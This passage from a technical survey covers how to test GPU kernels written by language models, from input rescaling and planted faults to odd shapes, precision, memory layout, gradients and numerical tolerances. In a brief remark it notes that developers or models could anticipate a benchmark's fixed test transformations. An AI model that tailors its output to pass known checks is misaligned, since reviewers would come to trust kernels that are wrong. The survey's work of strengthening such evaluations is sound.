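Negating the inputs exposed the most failures, because the most common shortcut relies on the inputs being positive. About 30% of those failures also appeared with one of the two rescaled versions of the inputs.

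The rescaled inputs revealed a different kind of fault. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that computes a variance as E[X²] − E[X]², which needs only one pass over the data. Its largest error was below 10⁻⁴ on the standard inputs, but rose to 0.236 when the inputs were multiplied by 3 and to 0.089 when they were multiplied by 0.01.

Computing the variance as E[X²] − E[X]² is unreliable when the mean is large compared with the spread. If the values have mean 1,000 and variance 1, E[X²] is about 1,000,001. Neighbouring fp32 numbers of that size are 0.0625 apart, so rounding E[X²] alone can shift the variance by about 3%. The relative error grows roughly as u · E[X²]/variance, where u is the unit roundoff. For uniform inputs on [0, 1), the formula causes little error because E[X²] is 1/3 and the variance is 1/12, a ratio of only four.

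Rescaling alone can't produce the cancellation to which *KernelBench-Verified* attributes the error of 0.236, because multiplying every X by 3 multiplies both E[X²] and the variance by nine and leaves their ratio unchanged. In this task, a matrix multiplication, a Swish activation and an added bias come before the variance. These steps may change the ratio, or the kernel may contain another fault. Adding a large constant to every input would be a more direct test of a normalisation layer on its own, but none of the four versions does this.

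The wrong-axis hinge loss passes all four. Rescaled random predictions are still independent of the targets. Negation has no effect because it flips the sign of both p and t, so their product is unchanged. *KernelBenchX*'s outliers would probably not expose the error either, since they fall at random positions.

The half-summed column before GELU would also be hard to catch this way. Multiplying the inputs by 3 should push the sums further into GELU's flat region. With negated inputs, the smallest of 16 values scattered around zero is still negative, so the sums stay negative too. Only the factor 0.01 looks promising, because it leaves little of the convolution's output except its own bias. That may bring the half-column sum close enough to zero for the error to show in GELU's output.

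### Measuring a suite with planted faults

Du and colleagues measured how much such suites add by planting faults in correct kernels and counting how many each suite detected. This technique, called mutation analysis, is common in software testing. They made 10,303 small changes, such as turning a plus into a minus, in kernels for 188 KernelBench problems. They kept 7,384 faults for which they had found at least one valid input that exposes the fault.

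KernelBench's five draws, at the original tolerance of 10⁻², missed 16.9% of these faults. They missed only 8.7% of the arithmetic faults, which make the output wrong on almost any input. Li and colleagues got a similar result with faults they planted themselves. Of 616 that demonstrably changed a kernel's behaviour, five draws missed 77, or 12.5%, and inputs with structured values exposed 69 of those 77. Li and colleagues could not classify another 450 planted faults, so the true share of faults missed may be higher.

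The *KernelBench-Verified* suite had a detection rate 8.5 percentage points higher than the original check on an enlarged set of faults that also covers whole models. Du and colleagues attribute 4.0 points to the four input versions and 4.5 to the tighter tolerance. Rescaling the inputs can't expose every fault, though. For example, a kernel that mishandles the leftover elements at the end of a tensor will pass with any values if the test shape leaves no remainder.

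### Harsh inputs and correct kernels

Using more extreme input values can make correct kernels fail. In a sum of 4,096 terms with mixed signs, the rounding errors grow as the terms grow. The positive and negative terms still largely cancel, so some sums stay near zero, where the test allows little more error than the fixed absolute tolerance. Du and colleagues found that a correct fp32 kernel failed the official check once they had scaled such inputs by a factor of 300. Much larger inputs of a single sign caused no failures, because nothing cancels and the error allowed by the relative tolerance grows with the output.

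The random test generator from *The Correctness Illusion* draws magnitudes across six powers of ten. A rebuilt version detected 86.2% of the planted faults, but rejected correct kernels 107 times.

*Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026) reports a more extreme case with ten faulty kernels and 16 correct ones. A strategy that injected infinities and NaNs reached 99% recall on the faulty kernels but also flagged 94% of the correct ones. Li and colleagues tested the same collection with their boundary values, which are finite, and flagged seven of the 16 correct kernels, while five ordinary draws flagged none. The boundary values and the ordinary draws both found all ten faulty kernels, so on this small set the boundary values added only false alarms.

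A test suite with extreme inputs needs a control to show that correct code can pass it. Du and colleagues accept a test input only if a known-correct kernel passes on it. This requires a correct implementation besides the reference, which developers may not have for a new operation.

### Inputs chosen for a particular task

A few well-chosen inputs can detect more faults than a larger number of random ones. Du and colleagues recorded which inputs exposed which planted faults, then picked the best combination for each problem. Two inputs per problem detected 98.0% of the faults, compared with 83.1% for KernelBench's five random draws. When they chose the inputs using half of the faults and tested them on the other half, the two inputs detected 94.8%.

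The best pair is typically one ordinary random tensor and one that targets a specific weakness. The ordinary tensor is worth keeping because it alone exposed 90 faults. In a tensor that is mostly zeros, for instance, a kernel that reads the wrong position usually reads another zero, which hides the fault. But this approach takes a lot of preparation, because someone has to write a correct CUDA kernel for every problem, plant faults in it and run the faulty versions on many inputs. The 94.8% also applies to faults of the same types in the same problems, and kernels from a language model may go wrong in other ways.

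Language models can also write targeted tests. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) noticed that some KernelBench tasks barely react to uniform inputs. For example, relu(x − 2) returns zero for every x below 2. They took three generated kernels for each single-operation task and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to look for flaws and write a test for each one. After checking the tests by hand, they ran them on all the kernels from Sakana AI's kernel-writing system, the AI CUDA Engineer. They concluded that KernelBench had overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31%.

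The 31% figure covers more than badly chosen values. Zhu and colleagues also criticise KernelBench for ignoring other shapes and memory layouts, and the one faulty kernel they print has an alleged threading error. They argue that it reads uninitialised shared memory when a block has more threads than elements to process. But in the printed code, every thread first stores its own partial sum, which is zero if it had no elements to add, so the read looks harmless unless the calling code reserves too little memory. The 31% is better read as a sign that KernelBench's test was too weak than as a precise error rate.

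A model can't prepare for tests written separately for each kernel. *KernelBench-Verified* acknowledges that developers or models could anticipate its four fixed transformations. It suggests having a language model read each kernel and write inputs designed to make it fail. As a first step, it had two language models review 453 fast kernels that had passed all four versions of the test. After manual review, four of these counted as wrong, though only the hinge loss kernel was a clear-cut case.

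- GPT-5.5's cumulative product stops working on a row once the running product has underflowed to zero, and leaves zeros in the remaining positions. For finite inputs this is correct, since zero times any finite number is zero. The test inputs are the larger problem. With values in [0, 1) the product reaches zero within about 150 of the 32,768 elements, so a kernel that computed only the first 150 columns would pass as well. Multiplying the inputs by 3 would make the product grow until it overflows, and this is one of the two combinations that the suite dropped.
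- A Gemini Flash kernel should scale 32 vectors to length 1 each and then divide all of them by their combined length. It divides by √32 instead, which is exact unless one of the vectors is zero. The benchmark's random inputs never produce that case.
- A Claude Sonnet kernel for a six-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network, starts from a state of zeros, whereas the reference starts from random numbers. After 512 steps the initial state has so little influence that the outputs differ by less than 10⁻³.

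The LSTM result depends on the weights as well as the inputs. At each step, the LSTM's forget gate determines how much of the old state is kept. With freshly initialised weights, it keeps roughly half, so the initial state fades within a few dozen steps. Trained weights can preserve the initial state for much longer, which might make the difference visible. The four transformations change only the inputs, so they don't test the effect of different weights.

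Better input values can't expose every bug. Vu and Tan estimate that testing every possible tensor input would still find only 47 of their 82 bugs. Most of the others depend on thread timing, writes outside the output tensor or what earlier programs left in memory.

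## Varying shapes, data types, memory layout and gradients

A test that always uses tensors of the same size can miss bugs no matter what values the tensors contain, because some of a kernel's code matters only at other sizes. Tests that use only one data type or memory layout, or that never compute a gradient, have similar gaps.

### The partly filled last block

Most GPU kernels process data in blocks of a fixed size. If the length of a row isn't a multiple of that size, the last block is only partly full, and the kernel needs extra code to handle it. Mistakes in this code, known as tail-mask bugs, have no effect when the data fill every block.

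The kernel language Triton requires the number of elements in a block to be a power of two. Triton's *Fused Softmax*, an official tutorial, therefore rounds each row length up to the next power of two and fills the extra positions with −∞. In condensed form:

```
cols = 0 .. BLOCK-1
mask = cols < n_cols                      # true where there is real data
row  = load(x + cols, mask, other=-inf)   # -inf everywhere else
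num  = exp(row - max(row))
out  = num / sum(num)
store(y + cols, out, mask)                # write only the real positions
```

Padding with −∞ adds nothing to the denominator, because e^(−∞) is 0. Suppose a programmer pads the row (1, 2, 3) with 0 instead. The kernel subtracts the maximum, 3, and the exponentials of the original entries are 0.135, 0.368 and 1. Each padded 0 becomes −3 and adds e⁻³ ≈ 0.050 to the sum.

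| Padding | Denominator | Outputs | Sum of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ (correct) | 1.503 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 1 |
| one 0, in a block of 4 | 1.553 | 0.087, 0.237, 0.644 | 0.968 |
| five 0s, in a block of 8 | 1.752 | 0.077, 0.210, 0.571 | 0.858 |

A row of length 4 in a block of 4 needs no padding, so the faulty kernel returns exactly what the correct one does, whatever values the row contains.

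The correct padding value is 0 for a sum, 1 for a product and −∞ for a maximum. In layer normalisation, padding with zeros doesn't affect the sum used to compute the mean μ. But subtracting μ turns each padded zero into −μ, which adds μ² to the sum of squares unless the kernel masks the padding again. Test inputs with a mean near zero would hide most of this error, even at lengths that require padding.

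Other code depends on the length too. A kernel that processes 1,000 elements in blocks of 256 needs four blocks. If it rounds down when calculating the number of blocks, it launches three and never processes the last 232 elements. With 1,024 elements, rounding down still gives four blocks, so the bug doesn't show. Fast kernels often load four fp32 numbers with one instruction, which works only at memory addresses divisible by 16. Du and colleagues had a language model write optimised kernels for 60 problems. Three were incorrect, and one of these crashed on a misaligned address because such a load had no guard.

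Testers can expose many of these bugs by choosing lengths that aren't multiples of the block size. The Triton tutorial checks its kernel on a matrix of 1,823 × 781 elements, so each row leaves 243 of the block's 1,024 positions for padding. *AutoKernel* (2026), which describes an agent that searches for faster kernels, first tries 8 to 10 input configurations in three data types, and later adds the sizes 1,023, 1,537 and 4,097, each one away from a multiple of 512.

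Testing an awkward length exposes a bug only if the tolerance is tight enough. For the 781-column softmax with zeros as padding and inputs drawn uniformly from [0, 1), the correct denominator, before subtracting the maximum, is about 1,342. The padding adds 243, which makes every output about 15% too small. But no output is much larger than 0.002, so no error exceeds about 0.0003. KernelBench's original tolerance of 10⁻² would accept the kernel at this length, but its newer fp32 tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would reject it.

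Du and colleagues found that KernelBench's own inputs missed 22.9% of the faults they had planted at loop and block boundaries, compared with 8.7% of arithmetic faults. They attribute the difference to the benchmark's sizes, which fill every block. But about half of the missed boundary faults come from three kinds of change that make a loop skip its first or last step. The changed code runs at every size, so the loose tolerance or the input values must have hidden the missing term. New shapes alone would not necessarily catch these faults.

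### Sarkar's seeded bugs

Sarkar tested the effect of shapes more directly in two studies from June 2026. Both use a collection that grew to 26 kernels, 16 correct and 10 faulty, some in Triton and some in NumPy, a Python library for arrays, as stand-ins. The faulty ones contain these bugs:

- two softmax kernels handle the padding wrongly, one of them by filling with 0 instead of −∞
- GELU lacks its factor of 0.5, and SiLU computes sigmoid(2x) instead of sigmoid(x)
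- RMS normalisation and L2 normalisation lack a square root
- leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by 0.1 instead of 0.01
- a matrix multiplication overwrites its running total instead of adding to it
- an attention kernel doesn't divide its scores by √D, where D is the length of each query vector, and another doesn't rescale its running total when it finds a new maximum

*The Correctness Illusion* compared the kernels with fp64 reference programs at randomly chosen sizes, including small and odd ones. The comparison flagged all ten faulty kernels and none of the correct ones, with the same results on five GPU models. *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* then compared seven ways of generating inputs. For each method, Sarkar ran every kernel eight times, giving 80 runs of faulty kernels and 128 of correct ones.

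| Method | What it changes | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | small and ordinary sizes, values from −10 to 10, fp32 and fp16 | 71% | 0% |
| Boundary | small sizes such as 1, 3 and 7 | 78% | 0% |
| Regular | sizes such as 128, 256 and 512 | 64% | 0% |
| fp32 only | one data type | 74% | 0% |
| fp16 only | one data type | 74% | 2% |
| NaN-injected | 5% of values become NaN, infinity or 0 | 94% | 73% |
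| Adversarial | zeros, tiny, large and non-finite values | 99% | 94% |

The last two methods raise false alarms because they put infinities and NaNs into the inputs, and Sarkar's validator fails any output that contains a NaN, even if the reference returns the same NaN in the same place. A correct kernel that passes a NaN through, as it should, therefore fails. This rule also fails faulty kernels for reasons unrelated to their bugs, so the 99% is no more reliable than the 94%. Sarkar acknowledges that the results can't separate the two causes, and recommends boundary sizes as the routine test until the validator accepts matching NaNs.

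Boundary sizes did better than regular ones overall only because they caught the tail-mask bugs in the two faulty softmax kernels. They exposed these bugs in 13 of 16 runs, while regular sizes exposed them in none. On the other eight kernels, boundary sizes did slightly worse, flagging 49 of 64 runs compared with 51 for regular sizes.

Very small sizes can hide bugs because some operations become trivial. If D is 1, dividing by √D changes nothing, so the attention kernel that omits the division is still correct. Boundary sizes flagged that kernel in 25% of runs, compared with 50% for the default mix. Overwriting a running total instead of adding to it is also harmless when a sum has only one term. *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* lists K = 1, where each sum in a matrix product has one term, as a size that exposes this bug, but *The Correctness Illusion* reports failures whenever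 K is above 1, as expected. A good set of shapes therefore needs ordinary sizes as well as small and ragged ones.

Even testing a length that needs padding doesn't guarantee detection. Boundary sizes exposed one of the softmax kernels in only five of eight runs. The input values may explain some of the misses, since if a row's largest entry is 9, a padded zero adds only e⁻⁹ ≈ 0.0001 to a denominator that is at least 1. A row of length 1 may also need no padding.

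*The Correctness Illusion* makes the stronger claim that all ten bugs pass the standard fixed-shape check. It doesn't state which shape and tolerance produced this result, and the claim is implausible for several of the bugs. For example, GELU(1) is 0.841, but the kernel without the factor of 0.5 returns 1.683, and an allclose check at 10⁻² allows a difference of less than 0.02 there. Sarkar attributes the supposed passes to an absolute tolerance larger than the error, but here that tolerance would be almost as large as the correct output. The comparison of input methods also contradicts the claim, since every method, including regular sizes, flagged the GELU, SiLU, leaky ReLU and two normalisation kernels in every run.

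A few of these bugs could pass the tests for reasons unrelated to shape. With inputs from [0, 1), leaky ReLU never uses its slope for negative numbers. With standard normal inputs and rows of 100,000 elements, the mean square in RMS normalisation is so close to 1 that omitting the square root typically changes the output by about 0.2%. The two softmax kernels provide the clear evidence for varying shapes.

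Sarkar also wrote the ten bugs himself, based on error patterns that he describes as documented for language models. The studies can show which methods find a given bug, but not how often models write it.

### Data types

A kernel that is correct in fp32 may overflow in fp16. Suppose it normalises a row of 4,096 values, each about 5, and sums their squares in fp16. The total should be about 102,400, but the largest finite fp16 number is 65,504, so the sum becomes infinite and, after the division, every output is zero.

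A long sum can also stop growing well below that limit. Between 2,048 and 4,096, neighbouring fp16 numbers are 2 apart, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. A kernel that adds 4,096 ones in a single fp16 running total stops at 2,048 and returns a mean of 0.5. In bf16, the total stops at 256. Well-written kernels avoid this by keeping the running total in fp32, even when the inputs are fp16.

Shah and Shrestha test data types and accumulation precision separately. One test runs each kernel in fp32, fp16 and bf16. Another gives it fp16 inputs and checks for errors too large to come from fp32 accumulation. In their calibration, the error from a deliberately faulty fp16 accumulator first crossed the threshold at a sum length of 2,048. The test would have missed the fault in shorter sums, so testing data types also requires large enough shapes.

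The tester also has to choose the reference's precision and inputs. If the reference runs in fp16 too, its own rounding errors become part of the expected answer. If it receives the original fp32 inputs, it starts from more precise values than the candidate does. Shah and Shrestha round the inputs and weights to the half-precision format once, then run the reference in fp32. Both programs then start from the same numbers, and the remaining difference comes from the candidate's arithmetic.

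Developers often don't write down the precision of the running total. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) proposes that they state it, along with the permitted inputs and tolerance. The test then uses inputs that would overflow a total kept in the input format but not one kept in the declared format. Veit also wants every such test to reject a known bad kernel that passes simple checks. One example is a matrix multiplication that switches to an fp16 total only for large blocks, so it gives correct results on small test matrices.

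Changing the test's data type doesn't catch every loss of precision. Du and colleagues planted 183 faults that round an fp32 kernel's output to fp16 before storing it, and KernelBench's inputs missed 169 of them at the original tolerance. Detecting them requires a tighter tolerance. Sarkar's studies didn't test bf16 because the NumPy-based test client doesn't support it and uses fp16 instead. The two formats fail differently because bf16 has a much wider range than fp16 but fewer significant digits.

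### Memory layout

Two tensors with the same shape and values can be laid out differently in memory. For each dimension, PyTorch stores a stride, the distance in memory between neighbouring elements along that dimension. A matrix with the rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) normally occupies memory in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Transposing it changes the strides but doesn't move the numbers. The result has the rows (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), but a kernel that assumes rows are stored one after another reads them as (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6).

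The kernel stays inside the tensor's memory and returns the right shape and data type, so it raises no error. A sum over all elements would even be correct. Such tensors, called non-contiguous, are common in real programs because transposing and slicing produce them.

The softmax kernel in Triton's tutorial handles only some of these layouts. It takes the stride between rows as an argument, so it works on a slice that keeps the first few columns of a wider matrix. But it assumes that the elements within a row are adjacent in memory, so it would read the wrong numbers from a transposed matrix. The tutorial's unit test can't reveal this because it uses a newly created tensor. A developer could also pass the stride between columns, copy the input into the standard order first, or raise an error for unsupported layouts.

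A harness can test other memory layouts without computing a new expected output. If it transposes a tensor, copies the result into standard order and transposes it back, the tensor has the same shape and values but different strides, so the reference's output should be the same up to rounding. Sarkar's generator produces tensors with varied strides, but the program that passes them to the kernels first converts every tensor to the standard layout, so neither study tested any other layout.

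### Parameters at their default values

A module's behaviour also depends on settings such as a slope, a stride or a small constant ε. A kernel that hardcodes a slope of 0.01 matches PyTorch's leaky ReLU when the test uses the default settings, but not when the slope is set to 0.2.

Learned parameters cause the same problem if the test uses a newly built module. PyTorch starts the scale of a normalisation layer at 1 and its offset at 0, so a kernel can ignore both and still pass. A new batch normalisation layer also has a stored mean of 0 and a stored variance of 1, so in evaluation mode a kernel that returned the input unchanged would be off by only about five parts in a million. A harness can catch these errors if it fills all parameters and stored statistics with random values, keeps the variances positive, and gives the reference and the rewritten module the same values. *Towards Robust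 Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), which introduces the robust-kbench suite, varies the initial state of a module as well as its inputs.

### Checking the backward pass

Training a network also requires a backward pass, which starts from the gradient g of the training loss with respect to a module's output and computes the gradients with respect to the module's inputs and weights. PyTorch derives the backward pass automatically for its own operations, but the developer has to write it for a custom kernel.

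A missing backward pass can go unnoticed. If the custom kernel lies on one branch of a network, gradients may still flow through the other branches. Training then continues without an error, but the weights that feed only into the kernel never change. Robust-kbench therefore tests both the forward and backward passes.

The simplest test runs the reference and the candidate forward on the same inputs, gives both the same g, and compares the gradients of every input and weight. The choice of g matters. Test code often adds up all the outputs and differentiates the total, which makes every element of g equal to 1. For softmax with output y, the correct gradient is

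∂L/∂x_i = y_i · (g_i − Σ_j g_j y_j).

The outputs of each row add up to 1, so if every g_j is 1, the gradient is zero everywhere, and a backward pass that always returned zeros would pass the test. Random values of g avoid this.

Another method compares the gradient with small changes in the output and needs no reference gradient. Let L(x) = Σ_i g_i f_i(x), where f is the module. For a random direction v and a small step h,

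(L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)) / 2h ≈ Σ_i v_i · ∂L/∂x_i.

The left side uses only the forward pass, and the right side uses the gradient under test. A large h makes the approximation poor, while a small h means subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which magnifies rounding errors. The best h is roughly the cube root of the unit roundoff u, which leaves a relative error of about u^(2/3) for a well-scaled function. The error is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ in fp64 and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ in fp32, but 0.6% in fp16, which is too coarse to reveal subtle mistakes.

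Shah and Shrestha include such a finite-difference test among their checks. It tests whether the backward pass matches the candidate's own forward pass, so it misses the error if both implement the same wrong formula. The forward output still has to match the reference. The method also fails where a function has a corner. At x = 0, it gives ReLU a slope of ½, while PyTorch uses 0.

For a kernel that works only in low precision, a slow fp64 program can supply the expected gradients instead. Shah and Shrestha checked their own backward pass for a family of recurrent layers this way. The relative error was at most 3.3 × 10⁻³, within their limit of 5 × 10⁻³, at every shape except the widest, where it was 5.21 × 10⁻³.

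Gradient tests need varied shapes too. A weight's gradient is a sum over the whole batch, so a batch size that causes no problem in the forward pass can leave a partly filled block in the backward pass.

### Whether a one-shape kernel is wrong

Researchers disagree about whether a kernel that works only at the tested shape is faulty. *KernelBench-Verified* defends its fixed shapes by arguing that CUDA kernels become fast by specialising for a shape. In its example, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for a chain of six operations on 64 channels, with the number 64 built into a loop. Because the loop count is fixed, the compiler can write out all 64 steps and keep intermediate values in registers, the fastest memory on the chip. The kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. The paper argues that testing other shapes would measure robustness to shape changes instead of the quality of the optimisation.

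Shah and Shrestha, by contrast, count failure at a new shape as a defect. In their audit of accepted machine-written kernels, 18.1% of those they could test this way failed. They reason that each kernel is meant to be a drop-in replacement for one PyTorch module, so it should accept what that module accepts. A kernel that rejects a new shape with a clear error message therefore still counts as a failure.

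The two language models that reviewed fast kernels for *KernelBench-Verified* also applied the stricter standard. Both models flagged the 64-channel kernel and a vision transformer kernel that adds up at most 128 terms in each dot product. The test uses an embedding size of 128, but the reference class defaults to 512. Both kernels check for sizes below their limit but silently ignore everything above it, so at the default size the transformer kernel would leave out three quarters of the terms in each dot product. After manual review, the researchers reclassified both kernels as legitimate.

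Speed is a good reason to build 64 into the compiled code, but not to return wrong numbers for 65. The Python or C++ code that launches the kernel could compare the channel count with 64 once per call, which takes negligible time, and raise an error or fall back to PyTorch if they differ. A kernel can also have a constant loop bound and still support more than one size. Triton's softmax tutorial fixes its block size at compile time and compiles a new version when a different row length needs one.

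When a kernel is compiled separately for each shape, it may load without error and then fail to compile at a particular size. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) graded model-written kernels shape by shape. Of 683 failures, 365 never compiled and 257 ran but returned wrong values. GPT-5.5's kernels compiled for every shape, while GLM-5.1's compiled for only 60.9% of shapes.

A written specification of the supported shapes would settle most cases. In an example from Veit, an attention kernel supports vector lengths of 64, 128 and 256, and must raise an error for any other. The test tries these lengths and their neighbours, such as 63 and 65. A kernel that returns plausible but wrong numbers at length 96, instead of raising an error, violates the specification. If a developer instead promises support for all multiples of 16, the kernel has to be correct at every multiple,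 including those that no benchmark uses.

Under such a rule, the 64-channel kernel would be correct if its developer declared that limit and added the check. The transformer kernel is harder to defend because the reference defaults to 512, so callers may use that size. A fallback to PyTorch for larger sizes would meet even the drop-in standard.

Shah and Shrestha had to settle such a case in their own code, where one kernel took the number of channels from its input without checking that the convolution weights had the same number. They added the check to both the kernel and the reference, since the operation has no meaning when the two numbers differ. The shape test then no longer applied to that kernel, because the reference also rejected the mismatched inputs.

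## Setting the numerical tolerance

A test needs a rule for how far apart the two outputs may be. Most tests use allclose with hand-picked absolute and relative tolerances. Whether those tolerances suit a kernel depends on the magnitude of its outputs, the length of its sums and the number format.

### What the two terms allow

The `allclose` function permits a difference of up to atol + rtol × |reference|, so the two terms are equal when |reference| is atol/rtol. KernelBench sets both tolerances to the same number, which makes this value 1. For outputs much closer to zero than that, the relative tolerance has practically no effect.

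In a softmax over 16,384 classes, for example, the average output is 1/16,384, or 6.1 × 10⁻⁵. With both tolerances at 10⁻³, the permitted difference is about 16 times the average output, and a kernel that returns only zeros passes unless some correct output exceeds 10⁻³. If the inputs are uniform on [0, 1), the largest output is only about 9.7 × 10⁻⁵, so the zeros pass even with both tolerances at 10⁻⁴. If the inputs are standard normal, about eight outputs in each row exceed 10⁻³, and the test rejects the zeros.

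Setting atol to 0 would solve this problem, since an rtol of 10⁻³ then permits a difference of only 6 × 10⁻⁸. But it would also require an exact match wherever the correct output is 0 and a near-exact match wherever it is close to 0, which correct kernels often can't achieve.

Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a faulty softmax of exactly this size that passed with both tolerances at 10⁻³. The startup's kernel-writing agent had merged a linear layer, dropout and softmax into one kernel for AMD's MI300X. The kernel kept a row of 16,384 fp32 numbers in shared memory, which used all 65,536 bytes the chip allows. It also declared two 128-byte arrays for finding the row's maximum and sum. These did not fit, but AMD's software launched the kernel anyway. The kernel read whatever happened to be in memory, returned garbage after 0.020 milliseconds, and appeared to run 104 times as fast as PyTorch.

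Wafer's engineers noticed the problem only because the measured time was implausibly short. The matrix multiplication alone takes about 69 billion arithmetic operations, so the chip would have had to perform 3.4 × 10¹⁵ per second, about 20 times its published fp32 peak. (Wafer's own estimate, 1,000 times the peak, is too high.) When the engineers repeated their existing checks by hand, the kernel passed again. It failed only on a newer version of AMD's software, which does not launch kernels that request too much shared memory.

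### How rounding error grows with the length of a sum

A tolerance should be no smaller than the rounding error of a correct kernel, and for sums that error can be estimated. Suppose a program adds x₁ to x_N one after another, and let T_k be the running total after k terms. Each addition rounds the total, which introduces a relative error δ_k of at most u. To a good approximation, the final error is the sum of all δ_k · T_k. No running total can be larger than Σ|x_i|, so

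|error| ≤ about N · u · Σ|x_i|.

The error reaches this size only if all the rounding errors go in the same direction. If they behave like independent random numbers with mean zero, they largely cancel, and the total error is typically no more than about √N · u · Σ|x_i|. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) gives a precise version from the numerical-analysis literature. The total error stays below λ · √N · u · Σ|x_i| with probability at least about 1 − 2N · exp(−λ²/2). For a million terms, λ = 6.2 is enough to make that probability about 99%.

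The following values are relative to Σ|x_i|:

| Sum | Worst case, N · u | Typical, √N · u |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ terms, fp32 | 6.0 × 10⁻² | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4,096 terms, fp16 running total | 2.0 | 3.1 × 10⁻² |
| 4,096 fp16 terms, fp32 running total | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the last case, the kernel still has to round the finished total to fp16, which can add another 4.9 × 10⁻⁴, more than the error accumulated before it. Even so, the error is about 60 times smaller than the typical error with an fp16 running total. Shah and Shrestha measured an error of 3.5 × 10⁻² for a deliberately faulty fp16 total at 2,048 terms, where √N · u is 2.2 × 10⁻², and set that test's threshold at 2 × 10⁻².

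*KernelBench-Verified* uses the same formula to justify its fp32 tolerance of 10⁻³, but it gives u = 2⁻²⁴ as 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, which is actually 2⁻²³. Its estimate for a million terms, 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, is therefore twice as large as it should be. After allowing for several reductions in a row and for functions such as the exponential, the paper arrives at 6 × 10⁻⁴. The correct value of u reduces this to 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is still above 10⁻⁴, so the mistake doesn't change the paper's conclusion.

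The order of additions also matters. If a kernel adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the pair sums in pairs, and so on, each of a million terms passes through only 20 additions. The worst-case error falls from N · u to 20u, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Two correct programs can therefore have very different errors, and the test has to allow for the less accurate one.

The √N estimate fails when rounding errors go in the same direction. For example, an fp16 running total of 4,096 ones stops at 2,048, an error of 50% instead of the estimated 3%. Shi warns that the random model of rounding errors doesn't hold for structured inputs such as tensors of identical values.

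### Input size and cancellation

The absolute error also depends on the magnitude of the input values. *MKEvolve* (2026), which presents a system that writes kernels in separately tested parts, measured the errors of correct matrix multiplications against an fp32 run on the CPU. For 1,024 × 1,024 fp32 matrices, the largest error was about 2 × 10⁻⁸ when the entries had a standard deviation of 0.01, and between 0.6 and 0.9 when they were uniform between −100 and 100. An atol of 10⁻⁴ would be thousands of times too loose for the small entries and thousands of times too strict for the large ones.

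In the same measurements, with standard normal entries, the mean fp32 error roughly doubled each time the matrix dimension N doubled. The error grows faster than √N because the running total also grows, with a typical size proportional to √N. The absolute error therefore grows like N, and the error relative to a typical output grows like √N. In bf16, the mean error only doubled when N quadrupled, because the error from rounding the finished output to bf16 is larger than the error from the sum and grows only as fast as the output.

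Relative error has no useful bound when positive and negative terms cancel. El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, describe the effect with the condition number of a sum of products,

κ = Σ|a_i x_i| / |Σ a_i x_i|.

The relative error of a sum can be as large as N · u · κ, where N is the number of terms, u is the unit roundoff, and κ is the sum of the terms' absolute values divided by the absolute value of their sum. If all terms have the same sign, κ is 1. In a product of matrices with standard normal entries and 131,072 terms per output, the absolute values of the terms add up to about 83,000, while a typical output is around 362 in size, so κ is about 230. For an output that happens to be 0.1, κ is about 830,000. Outputs can be arbitrarily close to zero, so κ has no upper limit and no rtol is large enough for every output.

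The absolute tolerance has to cover these cases. Ideally it would be proportional to u · Σ|a_i x_i|, which varies between output elements, but allclose accepts only one atol for the whole tensor.

Normalisation layers divide by a standard deviation or a root mean square, and if that number is close to zero, the division magnifies every earlier rounding error. Shi simulated correct bf16 implementations of the backward pass of RMS normalisation. They all passed with both tolerances at 0.00625 on ordinary Gaussian inputs, but needed 0.125, 20 times as much, on rows whose values were all close to zero.

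### One number for every operation

KernelBench uses the same fp32 tolerance of 10⁻⁴ for every operation. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) found that this causes both false acceptances and false rejections.

The three falsely accepted kernels all came from the softmax task with 393,216 elements per row, where no correct output is larger than 7 × 10⁻⁶. One lacked a barrier, the instruction that makes the threads in a block wait for one another. Another never wrote half of its outputs, and the third stored every value one position too far to the right. On a smaller matrix, the last two had maximum errors of 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ and 6.5 × 10⁻⁴.

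The false rejections came from matrix multiplication. A textbook kernel that adds 2²⁰ products from left to right differed from PyTorch by up to 53.5. The difference fell to about 0.03 with Kahan summation, which corrects each addition for the rounding error of the one before. Martínez and Sorensen had proved in Kuiper, a language for verified GPU code, that both versions compute the right product apart from rounding.

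They describe this task's outputs as of order one, but the outputs seem much larger from their numbers. If the inputs are uniform on [0, 1), as in many KernelBench tasks, the products average ¼ and the sum is about 262,000. The tolerance then permits a difference of about 26, so the kernel's error was twice the permitted difference. The Kahan result fits this, since neighbouring fp32 numbers just above 262,144 are 0.031 apart.

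A difference of 53.5 is then a relative error of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, more than three times √N · u, so the rounding errors probably didn't average out. Once the total passes 131,072, adding a product smaller than 1/128 leaves it unchanged, and the other rounding errors offset only part of this loss.

Martínez and Sorensen also tested five model-written matrix multiplication kernels in Triton, all of which failed at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. The kernels needed tolerances between 7.28 × 10⁻⁴ and 9.15 × 10⁻⁴ to pass, because Triton by default rounds fp32 inputs to TF32 before multiplying. All five passed at 10⁻⁴ when Martínez and Sorensen switched them to full fp32 precision, which is much slower.

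No single tolerance accepts the five Triton kernels and rejects both faulty softmax kernels. At 10⁻³, the Triton kernels pass, but so do both faulty softmax kernels, even on the smaller matrix. At 7 × 10⁻⁴, all five Triton kernels fail, while the faulty softmax kernel that shifts its outputs still passes.

### One number per data type

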